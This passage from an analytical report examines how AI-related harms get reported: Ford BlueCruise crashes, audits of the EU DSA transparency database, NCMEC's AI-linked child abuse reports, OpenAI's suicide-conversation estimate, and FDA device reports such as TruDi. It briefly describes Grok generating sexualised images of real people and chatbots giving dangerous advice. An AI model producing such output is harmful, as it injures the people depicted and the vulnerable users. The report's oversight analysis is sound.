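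Ford was already collecting data from these cars through more than one programme. The one the NTSB calls Telematic One records speed, location and whether BlueCruise is on, once a second, and sends the data to Ford in batches. In San Antonio, the data it captured stopped five and a half minutes before the crash. Telematic Two covers a random selection of cars and sends a few values whenever the driver-monitoring camera's output changes, for instance when it triggers a prompt to look at the road. Its last entry from the San Antonio car came six seconds before impact.

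That entry fell well inside the order's 30-second window, so Ford held evidence that BlueCruise had been in use, but the entry did not show that the car had then crashed. Ford built these programmes to evaluate BlueCruise, and they did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford also aggregates the data and removes identities for this work, although it can trace a dataset to a particular car for an investigation.

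In Philadelphia, by contrast, the car sent a signal that indicated a crash but not whether BlueCruise was on. Its emergency-call feature, 911 Assist, began dialling about two seconds after the crash and completed the call about seven minutes later. It transmitted the status of the seat belts and airbags, data that Ford later gave the NTSB. Ford would have had what it needed to recognise a reportable crash if its systems had combined a crash signal like this one with a record of BlueCruise use like the one from San Antonio.

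Ford learned of the San Antonio crash on 8 March, nearly two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an owners' forum that Ford staff monitor. The company obtained the police report and filed with NHTSA the next day. It learned of the Philadelphia crash on 4 April, a month after it happened. A state police officer had asked the NTSB whether it had experience with BlueCruise, and NTSB investigators then contacted Ford.

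The officer's question shows why the police are a weak source for this kind of report. Reading the cars' data required Ford's help and a special tool from the supplier of the driver-monitoring system. The NTSB said that without them, neither its investigators nor the local police could have established that BlueCruise was on. Federal rules specify what a car's crash recorder must store if it has one, but they don't require it to store whether driver assistance was in use.

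The rest of Ford's record looks similar, with no clear case of a customer's car alerting the company to a reportable crash before or after the two fatal ones. Of Ford's 35 Level 2 reports up to December 2025, 16 came from drivers or their representatives, and 11 lacked enough information to identify the source. Only two listed telematics as a source. One of those involved a Ford test vehicle, and the driver reported the other crash, according to its description.

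In letters dated 14 April 2026, NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require new cars capable of Level 2 driving to carry a telematic system that notifies the manufacturer of crashes meeting the order's criteria. It also asked NHTSA to require crash recorders to store information about driver assistance, including whether it was available and what alerts it gave. The two recommendations to Ford call for BlueCruise to detect distracted drivers better and to have automatic braking and speed limits that drivers can't override as easily. The NTSB asked Ford to respond within 90 days, but did not ask it to change its telematics.

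### Does the rule reward ignorance?

The BlueCruise case seems to support a common objection to reporting duties that depend on knowledge, which is that they give carmakers a reason to remain ignorant. A company has to report only the crashes it knows about, and that number depends partly on its own decisions, such as what its cars transmit. Because reports can lead to investigations and bad publicity, a company that invests in finding crashes ends up worse off than one that doesn't.

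The claim about knowledge is true, but the order limits how much a company can choose not to know. Ford could not have ignored the forum post once its staff had read it, because even an unverified allegation counts. NHTSA also checks company reports against police reports, press stories and consumer complaints to see whether companies are reporting what they should. A carmaker can still limit what it learns by designing cars that send it very little information about crashes.

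Ford's programmes show how such design choices affect what a company knows. Its cars had a wireless connection and already sent data about BlueCruise, but not about airbag deployment. Adding it would have meant changing what the cars transmitted, and the NTSB found that the programmes were capable of this.

It is harder to judge whether reports are costly enough to influence anyone. NHTSA estimates that the paperwork for each report takes two hours of staff time at an average of $126.29 an hour, or about $253, so Tesla's reports would have cost it less than $140,000 a year. The consequences of a report could cost far more, since NHTSA says that Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations, and a large number of reports invites unfavourable comparisons with companies that know less about their own crashes.

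Companies also have good commercial reasons to collect crash data. Engineers need it to improve the system, and lawyers need it to defend the company when a driver blames the automation. Tesla has kept collecting it despite topping every table of crash reports. If the order strongly rewarded companies for knowing less, Tesla would have the most to gain.

The objection is right that companies that know less end up with shorter records, whatever their intentions. But nobody has shown that a carmaker cut back its telemetry to avoid the order, and Ford's gap is just as consistent with programmes designed for another purpose. Ford's sources barely changed in the 19 months after the two crashes, though, and a rule that gave companies a strong reason to find their crashes should have produced some change by then.

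### The case for compulsory crash notification

The NTSB's proposal would remove much of the company's choice by requiring cars to notify their manufacturer automatically of a crash. Much of the equipment already exists, which should limit the cost. The NTSB cites a Consumer Reports finding that 16 carmakers offer automatic crash notification free, typically for five years, on at least some of their 2024 models. The European Union has required such systems in cars since 2018. But these systems were designed to call for help, so sending the manufacturer a record of driver assistance would be an extra function. Somebody would also have to pay for the connection after the free years ran out, for what could be most of the car's life.

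Handling the extra reports would be relatively cheap. Even if compulsory notification produced ten times as many Level 2 reports as NHTSA now expects, the staff time would cost the whole industry about $9.4 million a year at the agency's own rates. A better objection is that NHTSA's investigators might struggle to read 37,000 extra reports.

Privacy is the more serious objection. Ford's cars send telematic data only with the owner's consent, and owners can withdraw it later without losing BlueCruise. Emergency calling is off by default, and the San Antonio car apparently never made a call. Compulsory notification would take away the owner's choice when there is a crash, and the information could hurt the driver. The Philadelphia driver, who had been drinking and was speeding, would have had obvious reasons not to want the car to report the crash.

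To satisfy the order, the car could send its identity, the time and place, the airbag status and whether driver assistance had been on in the previous 30 seconds. It wouldn't need to send a continuous log of journeys or pictures from the driver-facing camera. NHTSA already removes the last six digits of the vehicle number and the day of the crash from its public files. Such a narrow message seems justified as a way to learn about crashes that kill other people, who never consented to anything. The case for sending more is much weaker.

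Even a perfect notification system would miss some reportable crashes. A car can detect when its airbags deploy, but not whether someone went to hospital an hour later, and it might not register a light blow to a cyclist. The record would therefore be more complete for violent collisions between vehicles than for injuries to people outside them.

The proposal also covers only new vehicles, which leaves out millions already on the road and devices that owners add themselves. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into comma.ai, which sells driver assistance devices that owners can install in about 15 minutes. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the investigation covers an estimated 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles. In one of the fatal crashes, a 2022 Toyota hit a stopped emergency vehicle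 in Louisiana. The agency identified the five crashes from reports under the order, a consumer complaint and its own inquiries to the police.

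## User complaints and company disclosures on online platforms

A car crash leaves damaged vehicles and often a police report, so NHTSA can check a carmaker's filings against other evidence. When an online platform harms someone, most of the evidence stays on the company's servers. If a recommendation system keeps showing a teenager videos about extreme dieting, or a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice, the user can complain to the company, which keeps the complaint and decides how to interpret it. The company also chooses which totals to publish, unless a law specifies them.

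Medical device makers also receive complaints, but they must report the serious ones to the FDA. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, companies publish their decisions about content but report only totals for the complaints behind them.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

If a woman finds a faked nude picture of herself on a social network, she can notify the platform under Article 16 of the DSA, which requires it to let anyone report content they consider illegal. If the platform takes the picture down, Article 17 requires it to send the person who posted the picture a statement of reasons, explaining why it acted and whether it used automated tools. The platform must also send the statement, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database. If the platform rejects her notice, there is no statement because it hasn't restricted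 anything. Either way, her own account of what happened doesn't reach the database.

Article 22 gives priority to notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations that have expertise in illegal content and approval from a national regulator. Platforms must also publish regular transparency reports with totals for notices, removals and appeals. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must include accuracy figures for their automated moderation. The Commission introduced standard templates for these reports in July 2025.

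Research cited in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) shows that users of the notice system often have to classify content under the law without legal training, and that trusted flaggers have few resources.

The database was still an advance. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that before it existed, outsiders mostly had totals covering six months or more and could learn little about individual decisions.

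### Two audits of the database

Two audits by overlapping teams in Pisa tested how far researchers can rely on these records. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353.12 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted in the database's first 100 days. The 2026 audit covered 630.27 million statements from the same platforms for the second half of 2025. Neither team drew a sample, so sampling error can't explain the differences they found.

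The platforms reported very different levels of automation. TikTok marked 92% of its decisions as fully automated in the first audit and 91% in the second. X marked none in the first and almost none in the second, yet dated nearly every decision to the day the user created the content, a combination Trujillo and colleagues call implausible.

Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated in either period. Yet Meta reported in its transparency report for April to September 2023 that it had automatically removed 46.68 million items from Facebook, or 94% of the total. Meta may have classified as "partially automated" what TikTok would have called "fully automated". A ranking of platforms by their use of AI could therefore reflect how their staff classify decisions rather than how much AI they use.

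The 2026 audit also compared the database's totals with those in the platforms' transparency reports, which should in principle match. Six of the eight platforms illustrate the range of results. YouTube's own-initiative figures exclude advertising.

| Platform | Own-initiative actions for breaking platform rules: database | Same: transparency report | Actions after user notices: database | Same: transparency report |
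|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million | 186,213 | 155,213 |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million | 59,412 | 95,993 |
| YouTube | 0.17 million | 29.95 million | 210,933 | 418,761 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million | 1,755,538 | 2,961 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million | 24,570 | 484 |
| X | None | 20.87 million | None | 388,095 |

Snapchat recorded nearly 600 times as many notice-based actions in the database as in its own report. It may have treated ordinary in-app reports as formal legal notices in only one of the two, but the published data aren't enough to confirm this.

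The discrepancy makes it hard to tell how much moderation starts with users. Across all eight platforms, the database contains about 2.3 million actions that followed user notices, or 0.4% of all statements. Snapchat supplied three-quarters of those actions. If the figure in Snapchat's transparency report is correct, the share of statements that followed user notices falls to about 0.1%.

Trusted flaggers account for only about 1,600 actions in the database and 3,500 in the transparency reports. YouTube reported 84 such actions but entered one in the database.

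### Decisions about content, not harm from AI

Even if every platform filled in the form perfectly, the database would record only restrictions. If an automated filter wrongly removes a breast cancer charity's post, the statement looks the same as one for any other nudity removal. If the charity appeals and wins, the reversal appears in the transparency report only as part of a total.

Recommendation systems appear in the record only when they restrict content. A platform has to file a statement when it demotes a video for breaking its rules, but not when its system recommends harmful but permitted videos to a teenager or when a chatbot gives bad advice.

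The accuracy figures in the transparency reports come closest to a record of the AI's own mistakes, though the companies calculate these figures themselves. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15% for user content. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that a system catches, so YouTube's system would have caught about three in every 2,000.

Both numbers can be true. If about 1% of items break the rules, a system that flags almost nothing will still be right about 99% of the time. But YouTube also reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements, and Trujillo and colleagues question whether the two figures are comparable. The figure was 52% for Facebook and 94% for TikTok. Nobody can conclude that TikTok's system is better without knowing how each company decided which items it should have caught.

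### A million false alarms about child abuse

In the United States, companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which makes the reports available to the police. Members of the public can report too, but NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21,181,300 reports from companies and 170,193 from the public. About 5,700 came directly from victims. Because companies file almost all the reports, they largely control what the record contains, including how much of it appears to involve AI.

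In July 2025 the New York Times reported that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The headline said AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet. About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon. The following January, Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) explained that Amazon had been scanning data it had collected to train AI models. Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

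The confusion began with a box on the reporting form labelled "Generative AI". In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford writes that companies ticked it for several reasons. A user might have generated a new abuse image, typed a request for one, or uploaded a known one as part of a prompt, or the company might have found a match for one in its training data, as Amazon did. Companies could give their reason in a text box, but NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports contained minimal data and did not include the file in question.

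The New York Times corrected its story after a day to say that the total included attempts to create material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the correction still missed the main explanation. By then, a press release for a Senate bill had cited the story as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

Most of Amazon's reports turned out not to involve any abuse material. Its software compared files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and the company set it to accept loose matches so as not to miss anything. In 2025, Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports from this scanning. After human review, it confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 1,093,671, a false positive rate of 99.6%. NCMEC's published total of 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025 still includes the retracted reports.

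Amazon's caution made sense for cleaning training data, where wrongly discarding a harmless picture matters little, but much less for filing reports, because NCMEC had to handle every one. The company told Engadget that its scanning could not supply the same detail as its consumer services (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). It has since promised to include actionable information where available, and NCMEC noted significant improvements in early 2026, so Amazon could have provided at least some of the missing detail.

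Excluding Amazon's training-data reports, roughly 400,000 remain for 2025. On its *Generative AI (GAI)* page, NCMEC sorts most of them by AI's role in the case.

| Connection with AI | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| User generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| User tried to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | More than 30,000 |
| User used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
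| Company found abuse material in training data | More than 12,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| Not enough information to tell | More than 133,000 |

These categories add up to about 330,000, which leaves some reports unexplained. Tech Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Soar 8,400%* (2026) compares the smaller total of 400,000 with 4,700 reports in 2023, but notes researchers' warning that reports are not confirmed cases. At least a third of the 400,000 concern material found in training data or are reports in which AI's role cannot be determined.

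Companies sometimes exaggerate AI's role, but they also miss it. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. Companies had flagged just over 11,000, although the form had let them do so since October 2023.

Counts by people who examine the images avoid some of these problems. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, found 6,310 such images made with AI between January and June 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). These figures are better evidence of growth than counts of ticked boxes, although they also depend on where the hotline's staff look.

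### What OpenAI disclosed about suicidal conversations

NCMEC staff can examine the individual reports they receive, but for chatbot conversations, outsiders often have only a percentage. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. This would be about 1.3 million people a week, based on the figure Mengesha and colleagues use of roughly 850 million weekly users in December 2025.

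No collection of complaints or news stories could have produced the number OpenAI disclosed. After researchers removed duplicates and general commentary, the OECD's monitor contained three US cases of chatbot-related suicide or self-harm for 2025. As of May 2026, Google had published no comparable figure for its chatbot, Gemini. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing a figure that makes its product look worse than a competitor's.

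But the 0.15% is based on what users wrote, so it can include conversations in which ChatGPT responded well. OpenAI published separate figures on how often its models gave "desired" and "undesired" answers in what it called challenging conversations about suicide and self-harm. Such conversations are useful for comparing models, but they can't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use, because a model will presumably do worse on them than on typical ones. OpenAI also presented some of these results as charts or relative changes, without absolute percentages.

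The 0.15% figure is also sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledged. If its software wrongly flagged one user in every 2,000, those false alarms would make up a third of the total. If the software missed many veiled references to suicide, the figure would be too low. Amazon's experience shows how large such errors can be before a person checks the results.

A bereaved parent who complains to a regulator can describe what the chatbot wrote over several months and what happened afterwards, neither of which OpenAI's percentage reveals. The regulator can ask for the full conversation and compare it with the parent's account. But complaints don't show how common such conversations are, and they depend on somebody finding the chat and connecting it with the harm. OpenAI's figure is the better guide to how many people raise the subject with ChatGPT, but neither source gives the rate at which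 ChatGPT makes things worse.

### Grok and harm in public view

Outsiders can report more about an AI system when its output is public. In early 2026, users of X used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real people. Outside researchers and users were able to supply counts because many of the images appeared openly on X. If the same requests had gone through a private chat window, only xAI could have counted them.

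Such counts leave out images that users kept private, and they depend on which posts a researcher can find and how the researcher defines "sexualised". Still, other people can review the same posts and dispute the count, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can review the data behind its 0.15% figure.

The official records were poorly suited to detecting a surge like this. The DSA database has a "synthetic media" label that should reveal an increase in AI-generated images, but in the second half of 2025 X had already applied it to nearly all of its statements, about 218,000 of them, and TikTok had never used it. X's statements also reached the database a median of 31 days after the decision. Even a correct label would show only that an image was synthetic, not whether Grok or another tool had made it.

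NCMEC also lists xAI among the companies whose 2025 child protection reports mostly lacked enough information to work out where the offence had happened. Like Amazon, xAI improved its reports in early 2026.

### When people notice before the monitors do

Companies that monitor their own systems may still need complaints from users. The best evidence on this comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which Sidhu and colleagues cite. The study examined hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. People raised 38.3% of them, and automated monitors raised the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people raised 13.7% of incidents.

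"People" includes Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, so the study doesn't show that users found 38.3% of the problems. Most incidents were unlike the harms in the cases above. Among the severe incidents the researchers studied closely, about half involved poor performance, such as slow or failing services, and 36% involved failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, including low-quality answers and faulty content filters.

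The study found that users often identified and reported that last group, which is the most relevant here. A monitor can easily count failed requests, but a fluent wrong answer is much harder to detect because the service has technically worked.

Reports from people were also more reliable. About 6.6% were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of the monitors' alerts. Reports from Microsoft's engineers probably lowered the rate for people, so customers' complaints alone may have been less accurate. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that complaints are mostly noise.

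Some of the gap may be temporary. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. The data also end in early 2024, so today's monitors may well catch more.

### Private data and outside access

Microsoft's policy was to hide the actual incident counts, so the study gives only percentages and scaled figures. Companies often have better reasons for keeping data private. Conversations about suicide are among the most sensitive records a company can hold. Sidhu and colleagues point out that even logging them raises privacy concerns, and that users may still be identifiable after their names are removed. Nobody could responsibly publish suspected abuse images either.

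Researchers reply that figures a company calculates about itself are very hard to check. The Pisa audits could show that a platform's two sets of numbers disagreed, but not which set was right, and they could not detect actions missing from both. Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, but Trujillo and colleagues cite investigations that found widespread obstacles. Platforms have also reduced the access they give voluntarily. In early 2023 Twitter, now X, ended the free data access that many researchers had relied on, and Reddit restricted its own, partly because AI companies had been training on the platforms' content without permission.

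Privacy is a much better reason to withhold conversations than to withhold an explanation of how a company produced a number. Amazon could have said from the start, as Pfefferkorn's letter does, that the reports came from scanning training data, that the matching was deliberately loose, and that as far as it knew, none of the material was AI-generated. This would have prevented months of confusion without exposing any users. OpenAI could likewise publish its definitions, sample sizes and the error rates of its detection software without releasing any chats.

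Insurers also want more data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared incident database that would combine public information with policyholders' private data. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from such a database, but insurers also have reason to want accurate figures because they lose money when they underestimate a risk.

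Even with explanations and pooled data, outsiders must still trust the company's own classification. To test it, an independent reader has to check some of the conversations. Approved researchers could do this on the company's own systems, with names removed and no right to take copies. If they checked 1,000 randomly chosen conversations that OpenAI's software had flagged, they could estimate the share of false alarms to within about three percentage points. This would be a serious intrusion for the people concerned, but the researchers would read only a small amount of text compared with what the company's software already scans.

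Finding the cases the software missed would be much harder. At a rate of 0.15%, a random sample of 1,000 users would contain only one or two people with signs of suicidal planning, so researchers would have to read the conversations of many thousands of people who never mentioned it.

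## Whether patients, clinicians and drivers can recognise an AI failure

Companies that run an AI system can search its logs for failures, but patients, clinicians and drivers mostly have to rely on what they see and feel at the time. Recognising an AI failure that way takes three separate abilities: noticing that something went wrong, knowing that an AI component was active (identification), and judging that it contributed (attribution).

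One person can easily have one ability and lack the others, as four typical cases show.

| Who might report | Noticing | Identification | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient who has a stroke after sinus surgery guided by software | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Driver whose car brakes hard on an empty highway | Yes | Yes, having switched the system on | Rarely |
| Radiologist who misses a tumour that the AI also missed | No, perhaps for years | Yes | Only after someone finds the tumour |
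| Passer-by who films a robotaxi speeding past a school | Yes | Yes, because nobody is driving | Usually |

Only the passer-by has all three, and even a passer-by can misjudge why a robotaxi failed. When the Waymo car in Austin drove past a school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, nobody on the pavement could have known that an agent was involved.

### Failures with nothing to notice

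Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease when only 30 of them have it. The device is badly miscalibrated, meaning its percentages don't match how often the disease occurs. But a doctor whose patient turns out to be healthy can't call the 80% wrong, because an 80% chance allows for one healthy patient in five. People can detect the error only by comparing many predictions with the final diagnoses, but they report events to the FDA one at a time.

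A slow decline in accuracy is just as hard to see. Suppose a clinic uses AI to screen 5,000 women a year for breast cancer, and 30 of them have a tumour. If the software goes from catching 90% of tumours to 80%, it will miss six a year instead of three. The three additional women whose tumours are missed will learn of them months or years later, perhaps from doctors at other hospitals. Accuracy can fall without any change to the software, for example if the clinic starts to see a different mix of patients.

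Bias can also stay hidden from the people it affects. Babic and colleagues describe a skin cancer program that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so raises more false alarms for paler patients. Each patient knows only their own result, so the clinic would have to compare false alarms by skin tone to find the bias.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should tell the FDA every quarter whether they have significantly updated a device's training data or its conditions of use have changed substantially. This would shift responsibility for reporting away from people who can't see the problem. They acknowledge that it would work only for changes the manufacturer knows about.

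Relying on AI can make clinicians worse at catching its errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found patient safety concerns in 31 of them, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. Junior doctors and non-specialists may benefit from AI assistance but also be more likely to accept its errors. If so, some of the staff who use these tools most will be among the least likely to report the tools' mistakes. Few of the studies discussed whether clinicians lose their skills over time, so there is less evidence for that.

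A clinician who follows bad advice from an AI system may see no sign of the error at the time. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), a Pennsylvania agency that collects incident reports from hospitals, expects such events to be underreported when the error comes to light only much later. Bad advice that clinicians ignore may also go unreported. Babic and colleagues give the example of emergency doctors who stop looking at a triage program because they find it useless.

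### Knowing that AI was involved

The Patient Safety Authority asks hospital staff to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their reports and to name the software or device. This makes AI events easier to find later, but staff can do it only if they know AI was involved. MedStar, a US hospital group, also lets staff flag AI problems in its reporting system. MedStar's Raj Ratwani calls this kind of reporting "a weak solution" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*. He says frontline users may blame a problem on something completely different.

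Other organisations are still expanding their use of staff reports. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, widened its reporting network in August 2026 to cover errors and near misses involving AI, according to *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026).

Identifying which devices use AI is difficult even for researchers who have the approval documents. According to the Reuters investigation in Tuoi Tre News, the FDA compiled its list of AI devices by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms and says the list isn't comprehensive. An analysis of 266 MAUDE reports from 2015 to 2021, cited in *From model failure to system harm* (2026), left out blood glucose meters because their approvals showed no sign of machine learning. Leaving out Dario's glucose meter would remove 29% of the reports in Babic and colleagues' collection.

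Software also changes after approval. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of radiology AI devices in which 44.9% had received software-version updates. A nurse reporting a failure may therefore name the right product but not know which version was running at the time.

### How many of these reports are about the AI

A report about an AI device may describe an event that had nothing to do with the AI. A 2024 study in *npj Digital Medicine* examined 429 reports about AI-enabled devices and classified 108 (25%) as potentially related to the AI. Another 148 contained too little information to tell.

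The share of potentially AI-related reports could therefore be from 25%, if none of the unclear reports counted, to 60%, if all of them did. More careful reading would not narrow that range much, because the unclear reports lack the details needed to classify them.

The earlier analysis of 266 reports looked more closely at what had gone wrong. Its researchers took 508 devices that published lists described as using AI, searched MAUDE for them, and kept the 25 whose approval documents or marketing confirmed that they used machine learning. Two researchers classified each report separately, then agreed on a final classification, with a third settling disputes. Manufacturers filed 241 of the reports, hospitals and other facilities 11, and volunteers 14.

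Harm occurred in 43 of the events (16%). Another 66% involved hazards that could have caused harm in other circumstances, and in 4% somebody stepped in to prevent harm.

Anyone in the room would have noticed most of these events. In 82% of them, the device had trouble acquiring data, usually because of a mechanical fault such as a scanner arm that moved by itself or a scan that stopped halfway. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 reports. The researchers attributed only 25 events, or 9%, mainly to an algorithm that gave a wrong or inaccurate result.

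Algorithms may well cause more than 9% of the failures in these devices. People are much more likely to report a moving scanner arm, which is obvious, than a wrong measurement, which can look exactly like a right one.

The researchers also separated problems with the device from problems with how people used it.

| Main problem | Reports | Reports with patient harm | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
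| Device | 248 | 33 | 13% |
| Use | 18 | 10 | 56% |

Use problems were about 4.2 times as likely to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The researchers concluded that safety work should focus more on how people use these devices. That is good advice, but the reporting rules could account for much of the difference. A manufacturer must report a dangerous malfunction even if it hurt nobody, while a user's harmless mistake is not a malfunction and will often go unreported.

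Suppose 100 device problems and 100 use problems occur, and ten of each harm a patient. People report all the harmful problems, 70% of the harmless device problems and only 9% of the harmless use problems. The record will then hold 73 device problems, 14% of them harmful, and 18 use problems, 56% of them harmful. This almost exactly matches the pattern in the table, even though the two kinds of problem were equally likely to cause harm.

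The label "use problem" is also disputable, because the researchers relied on the causes given in the reports, and manufacturers had filed nine-tenths of them. Five reports concerned people who checked themselves with a home heart monitor during a heart attack and got a result of normal sinus rhythm, meaning a regular heartbeat. The monitor can detect several rhythm disorders but not heart attacks, as its labelling states, so the manufacturer attributed these events to user error. At least one of these people delayed seeking care because of the result.

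The manufacturer was right that the device had worked as designed, but a frightened person with chest pain will predictably read "normal" as good news, and a company can account for that in its design. In two other reports, a maker of radiotherapy planning software wrote that its device had worked as designed but that it would consider changes to prevent similar mistakes.

Newer counts cover more reports but examine them in less depth. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, of which at least 115, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. That share is close to the 9% in the older analysis and far below the 25% in the 2024 study, mainly because the three used different criteria. Reuters counted reports that mentioned these problems, the older analysis looked for the main cause, and the 2024 study accepted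 any potential link to AI.

Ren and colleagues combined MAUDE reports with European safety notices and found recorded usage problems for 31 of 903 AI devices. Companies had recalled 12 of the 31 (39%), compared with 4% of the other devices. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers estimated that a usage problem was associated with 3.3 times the risk of recall, but the plausible range was from 0.97, meaning no increase, to 10.7. The link may partly reflect how often people report on a device, since a device with many reports has more chances to acquire any particular problem code.

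### The TruDi case

The injuries in the TruDi sinus surgery case were obvious, but their cause is still disputed. The FDA received fewer than three reports a year about TruDi before Acclarent added AI to it, and about 25 a year afterwards. The reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, including leaking cerebrospinal fluid, a punctured skull base and two strokes after damage to a major artery. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misled surgeons about where their instruments were.

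The AI features Acclarent advertised do something different. At the launch, Acclarent (2021) said that TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on a scan taken before surgery, so that the system can warn a surgeon who gets close to one. It said that TruPath calculates the shortest route that doesn't cross bone.

TruDi locates the instrument by magnetic tracking, according to the FDA clearance summary for version 3, which Innolitics reproduces. A pad generates a magnetic field that induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip. The system uses that current to calculate the tip's position and shows it on the scan. The summary compares versions 2 and 3 in detail but doesn't mention AI or machine learning, so even someone who read it might not learn that TruDi used AI.

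A report that the displayed position was wrong therefore points at least as much to tracking or calibration as to AI. The AI could still have contributed, either by mislabelling a structure and failing to trigger a warning or because the new software package disturbed the tracking.

TruDi displayed instruments incorrectly even before it had AI. In March 2019, Acclarent recalled 14 suction instruments because faulty calibration made the system show the tip pointing the wrong way, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0824-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020), a copy of the FDA record. In November 2021, six weeks after announcing the AI features, the company recalled another 1,543 miscalibrated suction instruments. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021) lists carotid artery damage as a possible result if a surgeon didn't notice the error.

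That second recall seriously weakens the comparison of reports before and after AI. The AI reached the market at about the same time as more than 1,500 instruments with a fault that could cause some of the same injuries. Without knowing which instrument each surgeon used, nobody can tell how many of the later reports are due to the AI and how many to the faulty instruments.

Software caused at least one location error. Acclarent began a recall in September 2023 because one type of curette, a scraping instrument, appeared in the wrong place when used with software version 2.3.1. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists the cause as "Software Design Change" but doesn't specify whether the change involved AI. Another recall, in October 2025, concerned certain hardware combinations, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0420-2026* (2025).

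The lawsuits are much more specific than the reports. Donna Fernihough had a stroke on the day of her sinus operation in May 2023, after damage to a carotid artery. Her suit alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool" and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify these allegations.

Acclarent denies the claims in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra, which now owns Acclarent, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between TruDi, its AI and any alleged injury. Integra is right that an FDA report can't establish a causal link, but the reports can't rule one out either. A court order also keeps some of the evidence from the public, including the surgeon's records in Erin Ralph's case.

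An investigator would need to know the software version, whether the AI features were on, which instrument the surgeon used and what the screen showed. Neither patient could have supplied any of these details. Some of them may be lost, because version 2 of TruDi did not support archiving patient data. The FDA cleared version 3, which does, in July 2023, after both strokes.

The FDA has previously struggled to establish causes from surgical navigation reports. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, describes 196 reports from 2013 to 2017 about a tracker that Medtronic made for its own navigation system. They covered two deaths, 34 serious injuries and 160 malfunctions. Instruments from other companies were involved in both deaths and 11 of the injuries, but only 15 of the malfunctions. The FDA still said the reports held too little information to determine whether those instruments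 had contributed.

The TruDi reports are a good reason to investigate how accurately the system locates instruments. They don't justify blaming the increase on AI.

### What drivers and passengers can add

Drivers usually know more about their own incidents than surgical patients do, because they are awake and turned on the system themselves. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking at highway speeds. Owners said the cars braked while they were using driver assistance, often without warning and sometimes repeatedly on one trip. The investigation covered about 416,000 cars, or roughly 1,200 cars per complaint.

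Tesla owners could notice the braking and identify the system involved, but most couldn't tell whether the car had misread a shadow, relied on a wrong speed limit or reacted to something real. Hundreds of people were describing the same behaviour in the same models, which still gave NHTSA enough reason to ask Tesla for the technical evidence.

The complaints also filled a gap in the official record, because the Standing General Order didn't require Tesla to report unnecessary braking that didn't lead to a crash. Owners were the obvious source for these near misses, but their complaints couldn't show how often the braking happened. Many affected owners will not have written to NHTSA, and others may have complained only after reading that it was a known problem.

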